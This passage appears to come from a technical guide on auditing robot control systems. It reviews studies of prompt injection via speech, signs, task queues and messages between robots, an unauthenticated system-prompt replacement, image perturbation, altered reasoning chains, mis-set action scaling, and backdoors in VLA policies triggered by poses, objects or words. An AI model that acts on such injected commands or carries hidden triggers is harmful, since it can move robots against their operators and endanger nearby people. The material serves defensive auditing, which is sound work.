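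Conversely, a settings file can list an input that the network never reads. The preprocessing settings for one π0.5 model list a seven-number hand pose alongside the usual body readings, but only tracing back from the network call can show whether the network receives it. If it doesn't, the auditor should record the pose as available but unread, because a later update could start using it. This trace does not measure how much each input affects the robot's actions.

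### A second text input in a driving model

Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, accepts navigation commands as well as its main text prompt. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors in the navigation text could change how the model drives. Their formula for the model lists only two inputs, visual observations and text, so someone who read only the formula would not know that the text has two parts.

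The researchers changed capital letters, scrambled words and added character errors, but left the non-text inputs unchanged. They allowed up to 100 attempts per driving scene and counted an attempt as successful if it added more than one metre to the model's usual error in predicting the vehicle's path. Corrupting the navigation commands succeeded in 12.4 per cent of cases, compared with 11.5 per cent for the main text. That difference is about two of the 195 scenes, so it gives no good reason to think the navigation input is more vulnerable, but an auditor only needs to know that it is not much safer.

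Both inputs also affected the explanation the model writes before it chooses a path. The researchers' overall measure of changed reasoning was 36.3 per cent for navigation commands and 42.2 per cent for the main text. But a changed explanation did not reliably come with a changed path, so these higher figures do not mean the attacker had that much control over the car.

The experiment shows disruption, as defined here, but not that someone can command the car through the navigation input. Any sufficiently large error counted as a success, and the attacker did not have to choose the route in advance. When the researchers gave the models clean, correctly spelled malicious prompts, the models largely ignored them.

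Listing every text input matters for where an operator puts a defence. Teymoorianfard and colleagues wrote a simple program that tidies capitals, spacing and spelling before the text reaches the model. On the earlier Alpamayo 1, it reduced the overall rate of changed reasoning from 83.6 to 42.8 per cent. If an operator installed such a program on the main prompt but forgot the navigation commands, corrupted navigation text would still reach the model uncorrected.

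### Drawing the rest of the installation

A trace through the robot's code stops where data enters that code. That might be an image from the camera driver or a reply from a cloud server, and someone could have altered the data before it got there. A data-flow diagram helps extend the search by showing the programs, the places where they store data, the people and services outside the system, and the data moving between them. Lines called trust boundaries separate the parts that the operator controls from the parts it does not, and data that crosses a boundary needs a check.

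In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) drew such a diagram for a ground robot. A language model in the cloud makes the robot's plans, so the system is not a VLA policy, but the same method applies to one. One boundary surrounds a nearby server with five programs and three data stores, and the other surrounds the robot. Data crosses these boundaries at six points: the user's interface, the link to the cloud model, an external camera, outside information services, the wireless link to the robot, and the robot's contact with its surroundings.

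At each point they went through STRIDE, a standard list of threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action later), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The most relevant to outside commands are spoofing, where someone pretends to be the sender, and tampering, where someone changes the data on the way.

The diagram showed several routes that a code trace could miss. The cloud model can consult an outside service while it prepares a plan, and someone who controls that service could insert instructions into what the model reads. The operator's server receives only the finished plan, not the exchange. A device fitted to the cable between the camera and the robot's computer could alter images before any software receives them. The server also stores information from earlier tasks, so malicious text could return to the prompt long after the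 attack.

A VLA policy small enough to run on the robot's own computer doesn't need a link to the cloud, so nobody can alter its prompts on that link. SmolVLA's faster arrangement uses a policy server that may be remote, so it needs a boundary between the robot and the server.

Nagaraja and colleagues did not test their analysis on a physical robot, and they deliberately left out attacks on the model's training data and on groups of robots. Those limits were reasonable for one study, but an auditor who copied their diagram would have the same gaps and might not notice them.

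### Checking against a list of attack surfaces

A general list of entry points can help an auditor find what a diagram leaves out. Liu and colleagues define twelve surfaces, which fall into five groups: development, incoming information, reasoning and decisions, infrastructure, and physical execution. For each surface, the auditor can check which rows of the input table it covers and, if it covers none, ask why. The table below shows how many of the 58 attack records and 61 defence records fall under each surface. Its examples are simplified from Liu and colleagues' definitions.

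| Surface | What to look for | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, data and supply chain | training data, weights, add-on components | 16 | 12 |
| User instruction | typed or spoken tasks | 15 | 8 |
| Context and memory | history, retrieved documents, tool results | 2 | 2 |
| Physical semantic environment | signs, screens and labels the robot reads | 10 | 5 |
| Perception and sensors | altered images, sound or laser measurements | 29 | 20 |
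| World state and body readings | object positions, joint angles, feedback | 4 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | written reasoning, attention, hidden values | 12 | 10 |
| Task planning | goals, subtasks, paths | 17 | 22 |
| Action and tool interfaces | action chunks, code, calls to tools | 29 | 46 |
| Middleware and network | messages between programs, cloud services | 6 | 2 |
| Communication between robots | messages and memory that robots share | 4 | 4 |
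| Execution control | motor commands, stopping, availability | 5 | 18 |

The attack column adds up to 149 because one record can cover several surfaces. A backdoor, for example, might enter through training data and respond to something in a camera image.

Liu and colleagues sort attacks by the first boundary crossed, so misleading signs and altered images belong to different surfaces. The problem begins with the sign if the robot correctly reads a misleading one, and with the sensor if someone alters the pixels of the camera image. A better camera might help against altered pixels, but it would only make the sign easier to read. To defend against signs, the operator has to decide whether text in the room should be able to change the task at all.

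The boundaries are harder to draw for an end-to-end policy, which may have no separate plan or description of the world. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that sorting such attacks involves judgement. An auditor can write "not present" beside task planning for a policy with no planner, but should check that no other program supplies one. Finding the data and who or what writes it matters more than categorizing them exactly.

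Some of the least-studied surfaces matter for outside commands. Context and memory has two attack records, and world state and body readings has four, compared with 29 for perception, so auditors currently have few published tests to copy for the first two. Liu and colleagues expect memory to become more important as robots keep more information between tasks. If an attacker could forge the diagnostic field in the shell game, the attack would probably belong under world state, and someone who tested only the cameras and the prompt would miss it.

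## Tracing signals that become images or instructions

The same instruction in a policy's log could have come from a keyboard, a microphone or another robot, and different people can send instructions through each of these.

The auditor traces each declared input upstream, past the point where the data enters the robot's code. At every step, the auditor records which component produced the data and who else could have put data there. The trace ends at something no program computed, such as a person speaking or light reaching a camera. Each converter on the way, such as a speech recogniser, gets its own row in the input table.

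The table below traces the signals that become the instruction for an imaginary kitchen robot. Its planner is a language model that writes one sentence at a time for the VLA policy. The planner has a system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before anyone makes a request.

| Component, going upstream | What it receives | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's instruction field | one sentence from the planner | the planner, and any program that can send to the field |
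| Planner | requests, system prompt, scene text, memory, other robots' messages | everyone listed below |
| Speech recogniser | sound | anyone within earshot, and any loudspeaker |
| Text reader | camera images | anyone who can put writing in view |
| Task queue | requests from an app or another program | account holders, and anyone who controls the queue's server |
| Link to other robots | messages in plain language | the other robots, and people who talk to them |
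| Prompt editor | a new system prompt | the operator, and anyone else the network lets in |

The instruction given to the policy has at least six sources in this system, though it might have only one without the planner. One source is the link to other robots, which connects to a second robot with its own microphone and camera.

Researchers have tested most of these routes, but on robots run by language models. Their results apply to a VLA policy only where a language model writes the policy's instruction.

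### Speech and distance readings

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) used a simulated wheeled robot running ROS 2, a common framework in which a robot's programs exchange messages on named channels called topics. A language model read text from one topic and drove the robot to zone A or zone B. The text reader and the speech recogniser both published to that topic, so a label on a box and a voice in the room reached the model as the same kind of text.

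For the audio test, Dorzhiev generated speech for three sentences that mentioned zone A but then told the robot to go to zone B. Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, transcribed each recording once. Dorzhiev then gave each transcript to the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash 30 times. The robot went to zone B in all 30 runs for two of the sentences and in 29 runs for the third, with the remaining run timing out.

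The thirty runs all used one transcript, so they measure only how reliably the model follows that text. The test used clean synthetic recordings and no microphone, so it doesn't measure how often a recogniser would pick up the sentence across a noisy kitchen. It also covered only one language model. In a separate test with typed text, two smaller models ignored a plain order to disregard earlier instructions in all 100 runs, but followed two other versions of the attack every time.

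Transcription gave no protection. The third sentence contained special markers that some language models use to set instructions apart. Whisper turned them into ordinary words, and its transcript had a word error rate of 92 per cent, yet the attack still worked. The same sentence, typed almost exactly as written, had succeeded in only 61 of 100 runs with that model, although 15 of the failures were timeouts. Whisper also dropped a clause from the harmless test sentence, so a converter can change a legitimate instruction even without an attacker.

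Dorzhiev's other converter worked on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It reduced 360 distance readings to a short description of eight directions and put that description in the model's system prompt. Dorzhiev published false readings to the LiDAR topic. The robot turned left when the readings showed one obstacle in front and stopped when they showed obstacles on every side. It also stopped when they showed that only the way ahead was clear. All 90 runs went as the attacker intended.

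These false readings are commands under the earlier definition, because the attacker could choose between a left turn and a stop by sending different messages along the same route. The range of commands was small, since the model could only answer with forward, left or stop. But the messages contained no suspicious instruction for the model to refuse, and turning away from an obstacle was a sensible response to the false description it received.

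Dorzhiev concedes that an attacker with this access could send commands straight to the motors over the same unprotected network. The argument for studying false readings is that they are harder to notice, because the log shows an obstacle and a reasonable response to it. The experiment ran without live sensor data, so there were no real readings to conflict with the false ones.

### Task queues and shared prompts

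The field where text enters a planner can matter as much as its content. *When Prompts Control Robots* compares two fields in a simulated kitchen where GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, makes the decisions. In some runs, the attacker's text went into the task description, as it might if someone took over a task queue. In others, it went into the robot's list of observations, to imitate text from a sign captured by the camera.

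The researchers compared a two-step harmful goal, breaking a mug and an egg, with a four-step harmful goal whose steps had to happen in order. When the goal came through the observation list, the robot completed an average of 63 per cent of the steps of the short goal but only 15 per cent of the long one. When it came through the task description, the averages were about 57 and 45 per cent. Each combination of wording, field and goal had only five runs, so small differences mean little, but the drop from 63 to 15 per cent is large.

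The paper's explanation is that the planning stage reads the task description but not the observations. This must be incomplete, because a later part of the paper describes the planning stage picking up injected observations. An auditor has to check which stages of the planner read each field, and may find the documentation inconsistent.

The researchers also tested two robots, Alice and Bob, controlled by a single language-model call that contained both robots' observations. When the attacker's text was in Alice's observations, Bob carried out at least one harmful action in all five runs. When the text was in Bob's observations, Alice did nothing harmful in any of the five runs. In a team of three, text in the first robot's observations affected each of the other two in three of five runs, but text in the last robot's observations affected neither.

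The paper attributes this to the order of the prompt, saying the model had already chosen Alice's action when it reached Bob's observations. That seems doubtful, because a language model normally processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. The order may still matter for another reason.

Inspecting Bob's observations would reveal nothing wrong, because the attacker's text came in through Alice. The teams of two and three robots completed both the real task and the harmful goal in 13 of their 30 attacked runs, so checking only that the real task was completed would have missed those attacks.

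### Messages from other robots

Robots that each have their own language model can pass an attacker's claim along in ordinary messages. In *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and a Qwen3 model in simulated patrol, hospital, escort and handover tasks. An outside attacker could only talk to one robot, while an inside attacker controlled one and could send messages in its name.

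The outsider tried to get the exposed robot to repeat an unsupported claim, such as that an area was clear, as a normal status report. When robots messaged each other as equals, the exposed robot passed on the claim and a teammate took it up in 93 per cent of attempts, even with safety rules in the prompts. When a central planner collected the robots' feedback and wrote the assignments, the figure was 30 per cent.

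The two kinds of team did different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show that a central planner prevents two-thirds of these attacks. A fairer comparison is with a third arrangement, in which a central planner wrote an initial plan and the robots then messaged each other. Teams with this arrangement did the same two tasks as the teams with central feedback, and the figure was 46 per cent. Central review probably helps, but by less than the first comparison suggests.

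The insider usually did more damage because it did not have to persuade the first robot. In one exception, a patrol task with GPT-4o, the outsider triggered an average of 6.2 of nine possible unsafe actions, while the insider triggered none.

An auditor who traces a message to another robot has to continue through that robot's inputs until the trace reaches a person or a sensor. The robot may really have sent the message, but the content could have come from a stranger who spoke to it.

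### A system prompt that a neighbour could replace

The clearest demonstration on real hardware involves Reachy Mini Lite, a small social robot that talks through a cloud-based language model. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examines the web interface for editing the robot's personality, which includes its system prompt. In the setup tested, any device on the same network could make changes through this interface without a password.

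The researchers replaced the system prompt from another computer in under two seconds, and the robot then answered in Spanish. A similar test from the robot's own host computer made it answer in French. The new personality survived a restart, so an attacker could have left long before anyone spoke to the robot.

Akingbola and colleagues first tried 11 handwritten prompts intended to make the model misbehave in conversation, and none succeeded. They note that this doesn't show the model would resist a determined attacker. The model's refusals also didn't help against the second route, where the attacker's words arrived as the robot's own standing instructions. One of the failed prompts still led the model to save to its memory a false claim that the user was an administrator, although nothing unauthorised followed in that session.

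The study showed that an outside command could change what a robot said. It did not verify that a new prompt could misuse the motors, camera or microphone, so it does not demonstrate an outside command to a moving arm.

A web page hosted outside the local network could also make a visitor's browser save a new personality on the robot, though the page could not activate that personality. Some networks stop wireless devices from contacting each other, which would block a neighbour's attack. The auditor therefore has to record how the network is configured as well as what the robot's software allows.

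The same weakness seems common in hobby projects. Akingbola and colleagues examined 59 public code repositories and found 12 genuine applications that combined robots or similar systems with language models. Of the 11 whose source code they could still read, 10 let anyone who could reach the application change something without logging in. These were mostly student and hobby projects, so the survey is weak evidence about commercial robots.

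### Working through a two-level robot

Suppose the kitchen robot runs a VLA policy fine-tuned on LIBERO's Goal suite, whose tasks include putting a bowl on the stove and putting it on a plate. The user asks the robot to put the bowl on the stove. A stranger has told a second robot that the stove is out of use, and that robot reports to the planner that bowls should go on the plate.

For this to work as a command, the planner has to receive the report and change the instruction, and the policy has to carry out the new one. The chance of success is

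P(command works) = P(received) × P(instruction changed, if received) × P(task done, if instructed)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the report always arrives, the planner changes the instruction half the time, and the policy succeeds at the plate task 95 per cent of the time. The attack then works in about 48 per cent of attempts. An auditor would have to measure all three rates. The studies above mostly concern the second, for other planners and prompts. The third is close to the policy's ordinary benchmark score, because the policy receives a correctly spelled instruction for a task it knows. If the planner's sentence is the only route from the report to the policy, the data-processing inequality applies, and the arm's actions can carry no more information about the report than that sentence does.

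A planner that sends instructions to a VLA policy may be easier to exploit than one that writes code. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang et al., 2026) reports that attempts to jailbreak robots often fail because the model writes logical errors or calls functions that do not exist. A VLA policy accepts any sentence, so the planner has no syntax to get wrong. The policy's training limits the attacker instead, since an arm that has learned ten tasks will probably not perform an eleventh well.

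The operator can make that limit strict by having the planner choose from a list of ten approved instructions. An attacker can then control at most which of the ten it chooses, which is about 3.3 bits per instruction, and can't make the planner write "throw the bowl". But the attacker can still swap one approved task for another. "Turn on the stove" may be on the list because a cook needs it, and it would be dangerous with a cloth lying on the burner.

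The two-level robot may also lack a safeguard that helped Bob. *When Prompts Control Robots* also reports a later experiment in which each robot had its own language-model call. The shared planner still put harmful steps on Bob's list in three of five runs, but Bob ignored them every time, apparently because his prompt also contained the original task. A VLA policy usually receives a single instruction, so if the planner changes "stove" to "plate", the policy has no original request to compare the instruction with.

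Without the planner, the speech recogniser writes directly to the instruction field. If it accepts the voice of a stranger who says "put the bowl on the plate", the policy will attempt the task. Dorzhiev's success rates still don't apply, because they come from sentences that named one destination and then overrode it with another, and a language model resolved the conflict. The study did not test how a VLA policy would respond to a sentence with two destinations.

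If the robot has no planner or microphone and takes instructions only from a keyboard, the LiDAR description, the other robot's report and the planner's system prompt have no way to reach the policy. The results for those routes would not apply to it.

### Following an image back to the scene

To trace an image, the auditor works back from the neural network through the resizing code, the camera driver and the cable or network link to the sensor and lens. The camera converts light into numbers, and signals other than light can disturb it.

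Sound could alter an image through a camera's stabiliser. Some cameras use a motion sensor, such as a gyroscope, to detect shaking, then shift the lens or image sensor to compensate. Ma and colleagues' review, discussed earlier, cites sound waves that make a gyroscope register false motion. If that happened in a camera with this kind of stabiliser, it would correct for movement that never occurred and could blur a still scene. The audit should therefore record whether each camera has a stabiliser. A fixed camera without one isn't exposed to this route, though radio interference might still disturb its electronics.

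A blurred image could easily make the arm miss a bowl, but that would only disrupt the task. To convey a command, the attacker would need one sound that makes the arm move the bowl to the plate and another that makes it move the bowl to the stove. Blur seems too crude for that because it smears whatever is already in view and cannot add an object such as a plate. The attacker could still choose when the blur happens, which might be enough to spoil a grasp.

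Replacing the image after it leaves the camera gives an attacker far more control. *BadWAM* assumes an attacker who can intercept each image, query the policy, and deliver a slightly altered version. Each pixel could change by at most about 8 of the 255 brightness steps. On LIBERO, this cut one model's success rate from 96.5 to 43.1 per cent. The success rates of two other models fell from 98.1 to 61.5 per cent and from 98.4 to 66.1 per cent.

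Much of the damage to those two came from noise of that size, whatever its pattern. Random changes within the same limit lowered their success to 71.0 and 75.2 per cent, and the careful search lowered it by only about nine more points in each case. The paper describes random noise as much weaker than its attack, which seems inconsistent with these figures.

The search was also slow. For one of the models, the researchers' prototype took about 3 to 29 seconds per action chunk, depending on how many variations it tried. A simulator can be paused for that long, but the delays would probably be obvious on a working robot. The prototype also collected a lot of statistics as it ran, so a faster version may be possible.

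*BadWAM* shows that an attacker can disrupt a robot by corrupting an image, but it doesn't show that the attacker can choose what the robot does. The search pushed the robot's actions as far as possible from its normal ones, and any failed task counted as a success for the attacker. This limit comes from the goal the researchers set, and the same access might allow more. For instance, someone who can replace whole images could show the policy a bowl in a different place, and the arm might reach there. If the attacker could choose the place, that would be a command sent through a declared input. *BadWAM* did not test how well this would work.

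### Remedies at the converter

The simplest remedy is to control who may write to each converter. On ROS 2, the SROS2 security features can require programs to prove their identity before they publish to a topic. Dorzhiev recommends these features against false LiDAR readings but did not test them. For Reachy Mini, Akingbola and colleagues recommend that the settings interface require a login token and accept only local connections by default. They also recommend logging the network address behind each change and adding a keyed checksum that reveals edited personality files. They published sample code for the token check but did not measure the effect of any of their recommendations.

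These protections seem worth having even without measurements, because the attacks depended on their absence. But they cover only the network. A speech recogniser is a legitimate program with permission to publish its transcripts, so SROS2 would accept a stranger's sentence as well as the owner's. It would also accept a status report from a robot that someone had given false information.

Auditors therefore have to check where a message's content came from as well as who sent it. Huang and colleagues built a program that inspects each message between robots and adds a warning if nothing supports the message's claim. With this program, the share of tests with a violation fell from 70.0 to 36.6 per cent, averaged over six combinations of team and attacker. The number of unsafe actions fell from 81 to 45.

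That is a real improvement, but more than a third of the tests still ended in a violation. The program helped least against an insider in the patrol team of ground robots and drones, where the violation rate fell only from 66.7 to 54.2 per cent. The evidence is thin because the tests used one language model, one task for each kind of team, and three runs of each combination.

The warning may also fail with a VLA policy. It works when a language model gives the labelled claim less weight, but a policy trained on short household instructions has probably never encountered such a label. The added words could even disrupt the policy, since Puthumanaillam and colleagues changed a robot's destination with a single stray letter. The warning should go to the planner, or to a program that can block the instruction, and the policy should receive only the approved sentence.

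A useful record for each instruction would include the final sentence, the time, the component that wrote it and everything that component had received. For speech, it should also include the audio, because the transcript may leave out a clause. This record would let an investigator trace Bob's harmful action to the text in Alice's observations. Keeping these records does not by itself stop the arm, and storing household conversations creates a privacy risk that some operators will reasonably refuse.

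Giving each robot its own language-model call limits how far an attacker's text can spread. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Bob did something harmful in three of five runs before this change and in none after it. Alice still followed the text in her own observations, so the robots together completed half of the harmful steps, down from 90 per cent. A more elaborate message later reached Bob through the robots' shared memory and made him act on it in one of five runs, after he had finished his real task. Separating the memories as well might close that route, but the robots would then share less information about the kitchen.

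For the two-level robot, a separate program could compare the planner's sentence with the user's request. It would catch "plate" in place of "stove", but it would also raise false alarms, because a good planner often adds steps the user never mentioned, such as opening a drawer before putting a spoon away. Asking the user to confirm mismatches is probably acceptable for a few risky actions but too annoying for the rest.

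The camera could attach a cryptographic signature to each picture, and the policy's computer could reject any picture that fails the check. This should block the attack *BadWAM* assumes, in which pictures are replaced in transit, provided the attacker cannot alter a picture before it is signed or after it is checked. The signature would also need to cover a time stamp or counter, or an attacker could resend an old picture whose signature is still valid. Signatures would not help with a blurred lens or a misleading sign in the scene, because the camera would sign those pictures too.

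## Checking weights, settings and intermediate text

Signing each picture and approving each instruction protects a policy only against changes made while the robot is working. The robot's actions also depend on data stored earlier, mainly the network's weights and settings files. Some policies also generate intermediate text before choosing an action, and that text can change as it passes between parts of the model. An auditor could trace every camera, sensor and message to its source without checking the weights, settings or intermediate text.

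### From the network's output to a movement

Many VLA policies output rescaled numbers rather than distances or angles. Before training, software rescales the recorded movements to a common range, because a network learns more easily from numbers of similar size. This step is called action normalisation. When the robot runs, other code converts the network's output back into physical units, using a low and a high value stored for each direction of movement. These values are taken from near the extremes of the training data.

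Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, writes the conversion for one direction as

a = q₀₁ + z(q₉₉ − q₀₁)

where z is the network's output on a scale from 0 to 1, q₀₁ and q₉₉ are the stored low and high values, and a is the movement that goes to the controller.

Suppose the sideways movements in the training data ran from −0.5 to 0.5, so an output of 0.5 means no sideways movement. If someone loads the numbers for a different set of tasks, say −0.2 and 0.6, an output of 0.5 gives a movement of 0.2, and an output of 0.9 gives 0.52 instead of 0.4. The arm then drifts sideways whenever the policy's output should hold it still, even though the weights, images, instruction and network output are unchanged.

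The range of the actions also matters, because some software, such as the MIKASA-Robo-VLA benchmark, scales them from −1 to 1. The midpoint of that scale is 0, but a program that put 0 into the formula above would send the arm sideways at −0.5, the lowest value.

Developers usually store these numbers under a name for each dataset, and whoever sets up the robot picks a name in the settings. That person can easily copy the wrong name from a related project. Tai tested this mistake on LIBERO with recorded demonstrations instead of a live policy. Each test rescaled a demonstration's actions with the right numbers, converted them back with the wrong ones, and replayed the result from the original starting position. The tests used only demonstrations that succeeded when converted back with the right numbers, which were 28 of 30 for the Goal suite.

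| Suite replayed | Successes with the right numbers | With Goal's | With Spatial's | With Long's | With a mixed dataset's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 28 of 28 | (right) | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Spatial | 26 of 26 | 4 | (right) | 0 | 3 |
| Object | 28 of 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | 23 of 23 | 0 | 0 | (right) | 1 |

Smaller errors also caused failures. When Tai moved the Goal suite's numbers a quarter of the way towards the Long suite's, 17 of the 28 demonstrations still succeeded. When the numbers were moved halfway, seven succeeded.

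No network ran in these tests, so the replayed arm could not react to anything. A live policy receives new pictures and might correct some of the drift, but it might also end up in positions that never appeared in its training data. The results show that wrong numbers alone can ruin a good sequence of actions, but they don't show how often a live policy would fail.

The shift came from a plausible mistake, not an attacker. Someone who deliberately edited the file could choose the shift's size and direction, and so gain some control over the arm. But the same shift applies to every action in every task, so it would be a clumsy way to make the robot choose the plate over the stove.

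### Comparing settings before the robot moves

An auditor can calculate the effect of a wrong scaling file without running the policy. If c marks the correct numbers and w the wrong ones, the change in the movement is

Δ = (q₀₁ʷ − q₀₁ᶜ) + z[(q₉₉ʷ − q₀₁ʷ) − (q₉₉ᶜ − q₀₁ᶜ)]

The first bracket is the shift in the low value, and the square bracket is the change in the range's width. In the example above, Δ = 0.3 − 0.2z, which gives the errors of 0.2 and 0.12 found earlier. The formula includes neither the weights nor the camera images.

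Tai turns this into a check called ExecSpec. It takes a set of known physical actions, rescales them with the intended numbers, and converts them back with both the intended and the installed numbers. It then reports the average and largest differences, which directions of movement account for them, and whether the gripper is affected. It also compares the directions each file lists for rescaling, since a direction missing from one list would pass through unconverted.

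The size of the difference is a poor guide to the harm it will do. On the Goal suite, the mixed dataset's numbers changed only 0.3 per cent of the sampled actions by more than 0.20, but 23 of 28 replays failed. The Spatial suite's numbers changed 8.9 per cent of the actions by more than 0.20 but caused fewer failures. Tai presents 0.20 as a convenient reporting threshold and warns against using it as a safety limit. Two copies of the same settings should match exactly, so it would be more sensible to stop the run on any difference until someone explains it.

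The check needs a trustworthy reference copy of the intended numbers, because an attacker who can edit both that copy and the installed file can make the check report no difference. The check also covers only one setting. Tai argues that two installations are the same policy only if they would send the same physical actions in every situation, which also depends on how the software prepares images and text and on conventions such as which number means "open gripper". The list that renames camera inputs, the default prompt, and the statistics for rescaling body readings all need the same comparison.

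### A reasoning chain between the inputs and the action

DeepThinkVLA, a policy with 2.9 billion parameters, first generates a short reasoning chain that describes where things are and what to do next. The part of the model that produces the actions then takes this chain as input, along with the images and the instruction. Anyone who could alter the chain before that step could therefore influence the robot without changing the images or the instruction.

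*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tested this in simulation. The researchers have since changed the paper's title and much of its analysis. The current version, which has a note from October 2026, reports a more careful experiment on LIBERO's Goal suite, where only language distinguishes the tasks. They replaced object names with others from a list of 29, in the chain, the instruction, or both, and ran 600 episodes of each combination.

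| Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| intact | written by the policy | 97.3% |
| intact | names replaced | 76.5% |
| names replaced | written by the policy from that instruction | 11.5% |
| names replaced | correct chain inserted | 59.3% |

Altering the chain while leaving the images and instruction intact lowered success by 20.8 percentage points. The effect varied a lot between tasks. Success was unaffected for putting the bowl on top of the cabinet, but fell from 91.7 to 53.3 per cent for putting the wine bottle on the rack.

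The last row shows whether a correct chain can make up for a bad instruction. The correct chain recovered 47.8 points but left the success rate 38.0 points below normal. Before running this test, Trinh and colleagues recorded a prediction that the gap would be between 5 and 15 points, because they expected the robot to choose its object almost entirely from the chain. They report that this prediction failed, though the test did confirm that the chain has some influence on the choice. An operator who protects only the chain or only the instruction therefore leaves the robot exposed.

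It is less clear whether altered text could command the robot or only disrupt it, because the researchers scored success at the original task and did not check whether the robot pursued the new one. They looked at five episodes in which the instruction was to turn on the stove but the chain named something else. In three, the named object was not in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the chain named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it. Those two episodes suggest that altered text can command the robot, but five episodes of one task are very little evidence. Most of the names on the list belong to objects missing from the scene, so an attacker who chose names from the scene might have an effect larger than 20.8 points.

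Some of those 20.8 points could also come from the act of inserting text. When the researchers reinserted the policy's own unaltered chain, the first action changed by at most 0.024. However, they checked this at only one moment and never ran whole episodes that way.

### A policy with no chain to alter

The first version of the paper tested seven kinds of alteration to the chain on 40 tasks. Replacing object names lowered success by 8.3 points on average. Shuffling the sentences or reversing words such as "left" and "right" made little difference. Replacing each chain with a plausible but wrong plan written by a large language model lowered success by only 0.5 points, perhaps because the plans still mentioned many of the right objects. The first version concluded that object names were the only part of the chain that mattered. The current version keeps most of these results as background,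 but its formal test covers only the Goal suite.

The first version also included OpenVLA-OFT, which acts without writing a chain, and described it as entirely immune to these attacks. This is the closest published case on whether a missing channel protects a policy, but the experiment did not test the immunity. The paper gives no success rates for OpenVLA-OFT with an altered chain because the model has no chain to alter. Its immunity follows from its design, like that of the robot without a radio receiver.

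Trinh and colleagues measured the effect of replacing names in OpenVLA-OFT's instruction. Success on the Goal suite fell from 41.2 to 8.5 per cent, so the model does respond to words in an input it processes.

There is also reason to doubt that the model was running properly. It averaged only 52.2 per cent before any alterations, including 44.8 per cent on the Spatial suite, where Cui and colleagues reported 97 per cent. Wrong action scaling or many other errors could produce such a gap, and the paper does not explain it. The current version omits the comparison. A more informative experiment would send chain-like text to the full software around OpenVLA-OFT and check whether any program adds it to the prompt.

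To audit a policy that writes a reasoning chain, the auditor should record the text both as the model writes it and as the action-producing part receives it, then explain any difference. In DeepThinkVLA both parts belong to one model, so an attacker would probably need access to the running program to change the text between them. If two programs exchange the text over a network, the operator should also authenticate that link.

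The first version suggests a simple extra check, rejecting any chain that does not mention the objects in the instruction. In a small test, this caught all 30 altered chains and wrongly rejected one of 30 normal ones. The check would miss an attacker who changed the instruction earlier, because the policy would write a chain that agreed with the false instruction.

### Installing a response in advance

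A backdoor is a response that someone trains into a network and that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. Because the attacker trains in the response before the robot is in use, the trigger only has to activate it and can be as simple as a word or an object on the table. In terms of the earlier argument, a trigger that is either present or absent carries at most one bit, but the response can be as elaborate as the attacker's training allows.

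The trigger still has to reach the policy through one of its inputs, so the auditor can use the input table to rule out some triggers without knowing anything about the weights.

*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the arm's starting joint positions as the trigger. In the paper's scenario, a maintenance technician leaves the arm in a slightly unusual pose. The researchers used a search program to look for a pose close enough to normal to escape notice but different enough for a policy to learn, then paired it with reversed movements in a tenth of the training data. The attacker does not need access to the victim's model, since poses found using one model worked about equally well on others.

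In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who controls a base model before its release. Their method, INFUSE, uses an ordinary object, such as a blue mug, as the trigger. Bühler and Schutera used a made-up word in the instruction as the trigger. To make each poisoned episode, they repeated one still image from a normal recording and replaced every action with the same fixed position.

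| Study and setting | How the trigger arrives | What the attacker controls | Normal success (without backdoor) | Success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, SmolVLA moving a block on a real arm | starting joint positions | a tenth of the training data | 87.8% (91.0%) | 8.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues, OpenVLA on LIBERO after further training | object in view | the base model | 95.0% (96.4%) | 3.1% |
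| Bühler and Schutera, SmolVLA moving a brick on a real arm | word in the instruction | 3 episodes added to 320 | about 50% (about 50%) | 0% |

An operator who tested any of these policies on ordinary tasks would see little or no sign of trouble.

Bühler and Schutera found that one poisoned episode cut the success rate to 6.7 per cent when the instruction contained the trigger word. The arm still moved in roughly the right way but usually failed to finish the task. With three poisoned episodes, the arm went to the fixed position the researchers had chosen. It did so wherever the trigger word appeared in the instruction, although the training examples had always put the word at the front. The trigger word therefore worked as a very limited command as well as a disruption.

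Even a policy with no poisoned training data succeeded only 27.8 per cent of the time when the strange word was in its instruction. An auditor who tries odd words and sees more failures has therefore not necessarily found a backdoor. A robot repeatedly moving to the same irrelevant position is much stronger evidence of one.

### Joint positions as a trigger

Guo and colleagues tested five policies on five tasks with a low-cost robot arm. The poisoned policies failed in 89.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials with the trigger pose. Without it, their success rates were at most 3.7 percentage points below those of the unpoisoned policies. Earlier backdoors that used visible objects as triggers caused failure in only 35.8 to 76.2 per cent of trials on the same arm. The researchers attribute these lower rates to changes in lighting and viewpoint.

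The LIBERO results are less consistent. In most of them, the policy failed 81.5 to 90.1 per cent of the time with the trigger, about as often as with visible objects. But on the Long suite, a policy called ACT failed in 45.7 per cent of episodes with the trigger and 51.7 per cent without it. The diffusion policy shows the same pattern. Taken at face value, these two results give no sign that the trigger worked. The attack's success rate includes every failure with the trigger, so a policy that often fails anyway will produce a high score even if the trigger has no effect.

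It is also unclear whether the policy gets the pose from the joint readings, from camera images of the arm, or both. OpenVLA's original release takes an image and an instruction, but no joint readings. If the researchers used it unchanged, the trigger must have worked through the image. Removing the joint readings from a policy might therefore not remove the backdoor.

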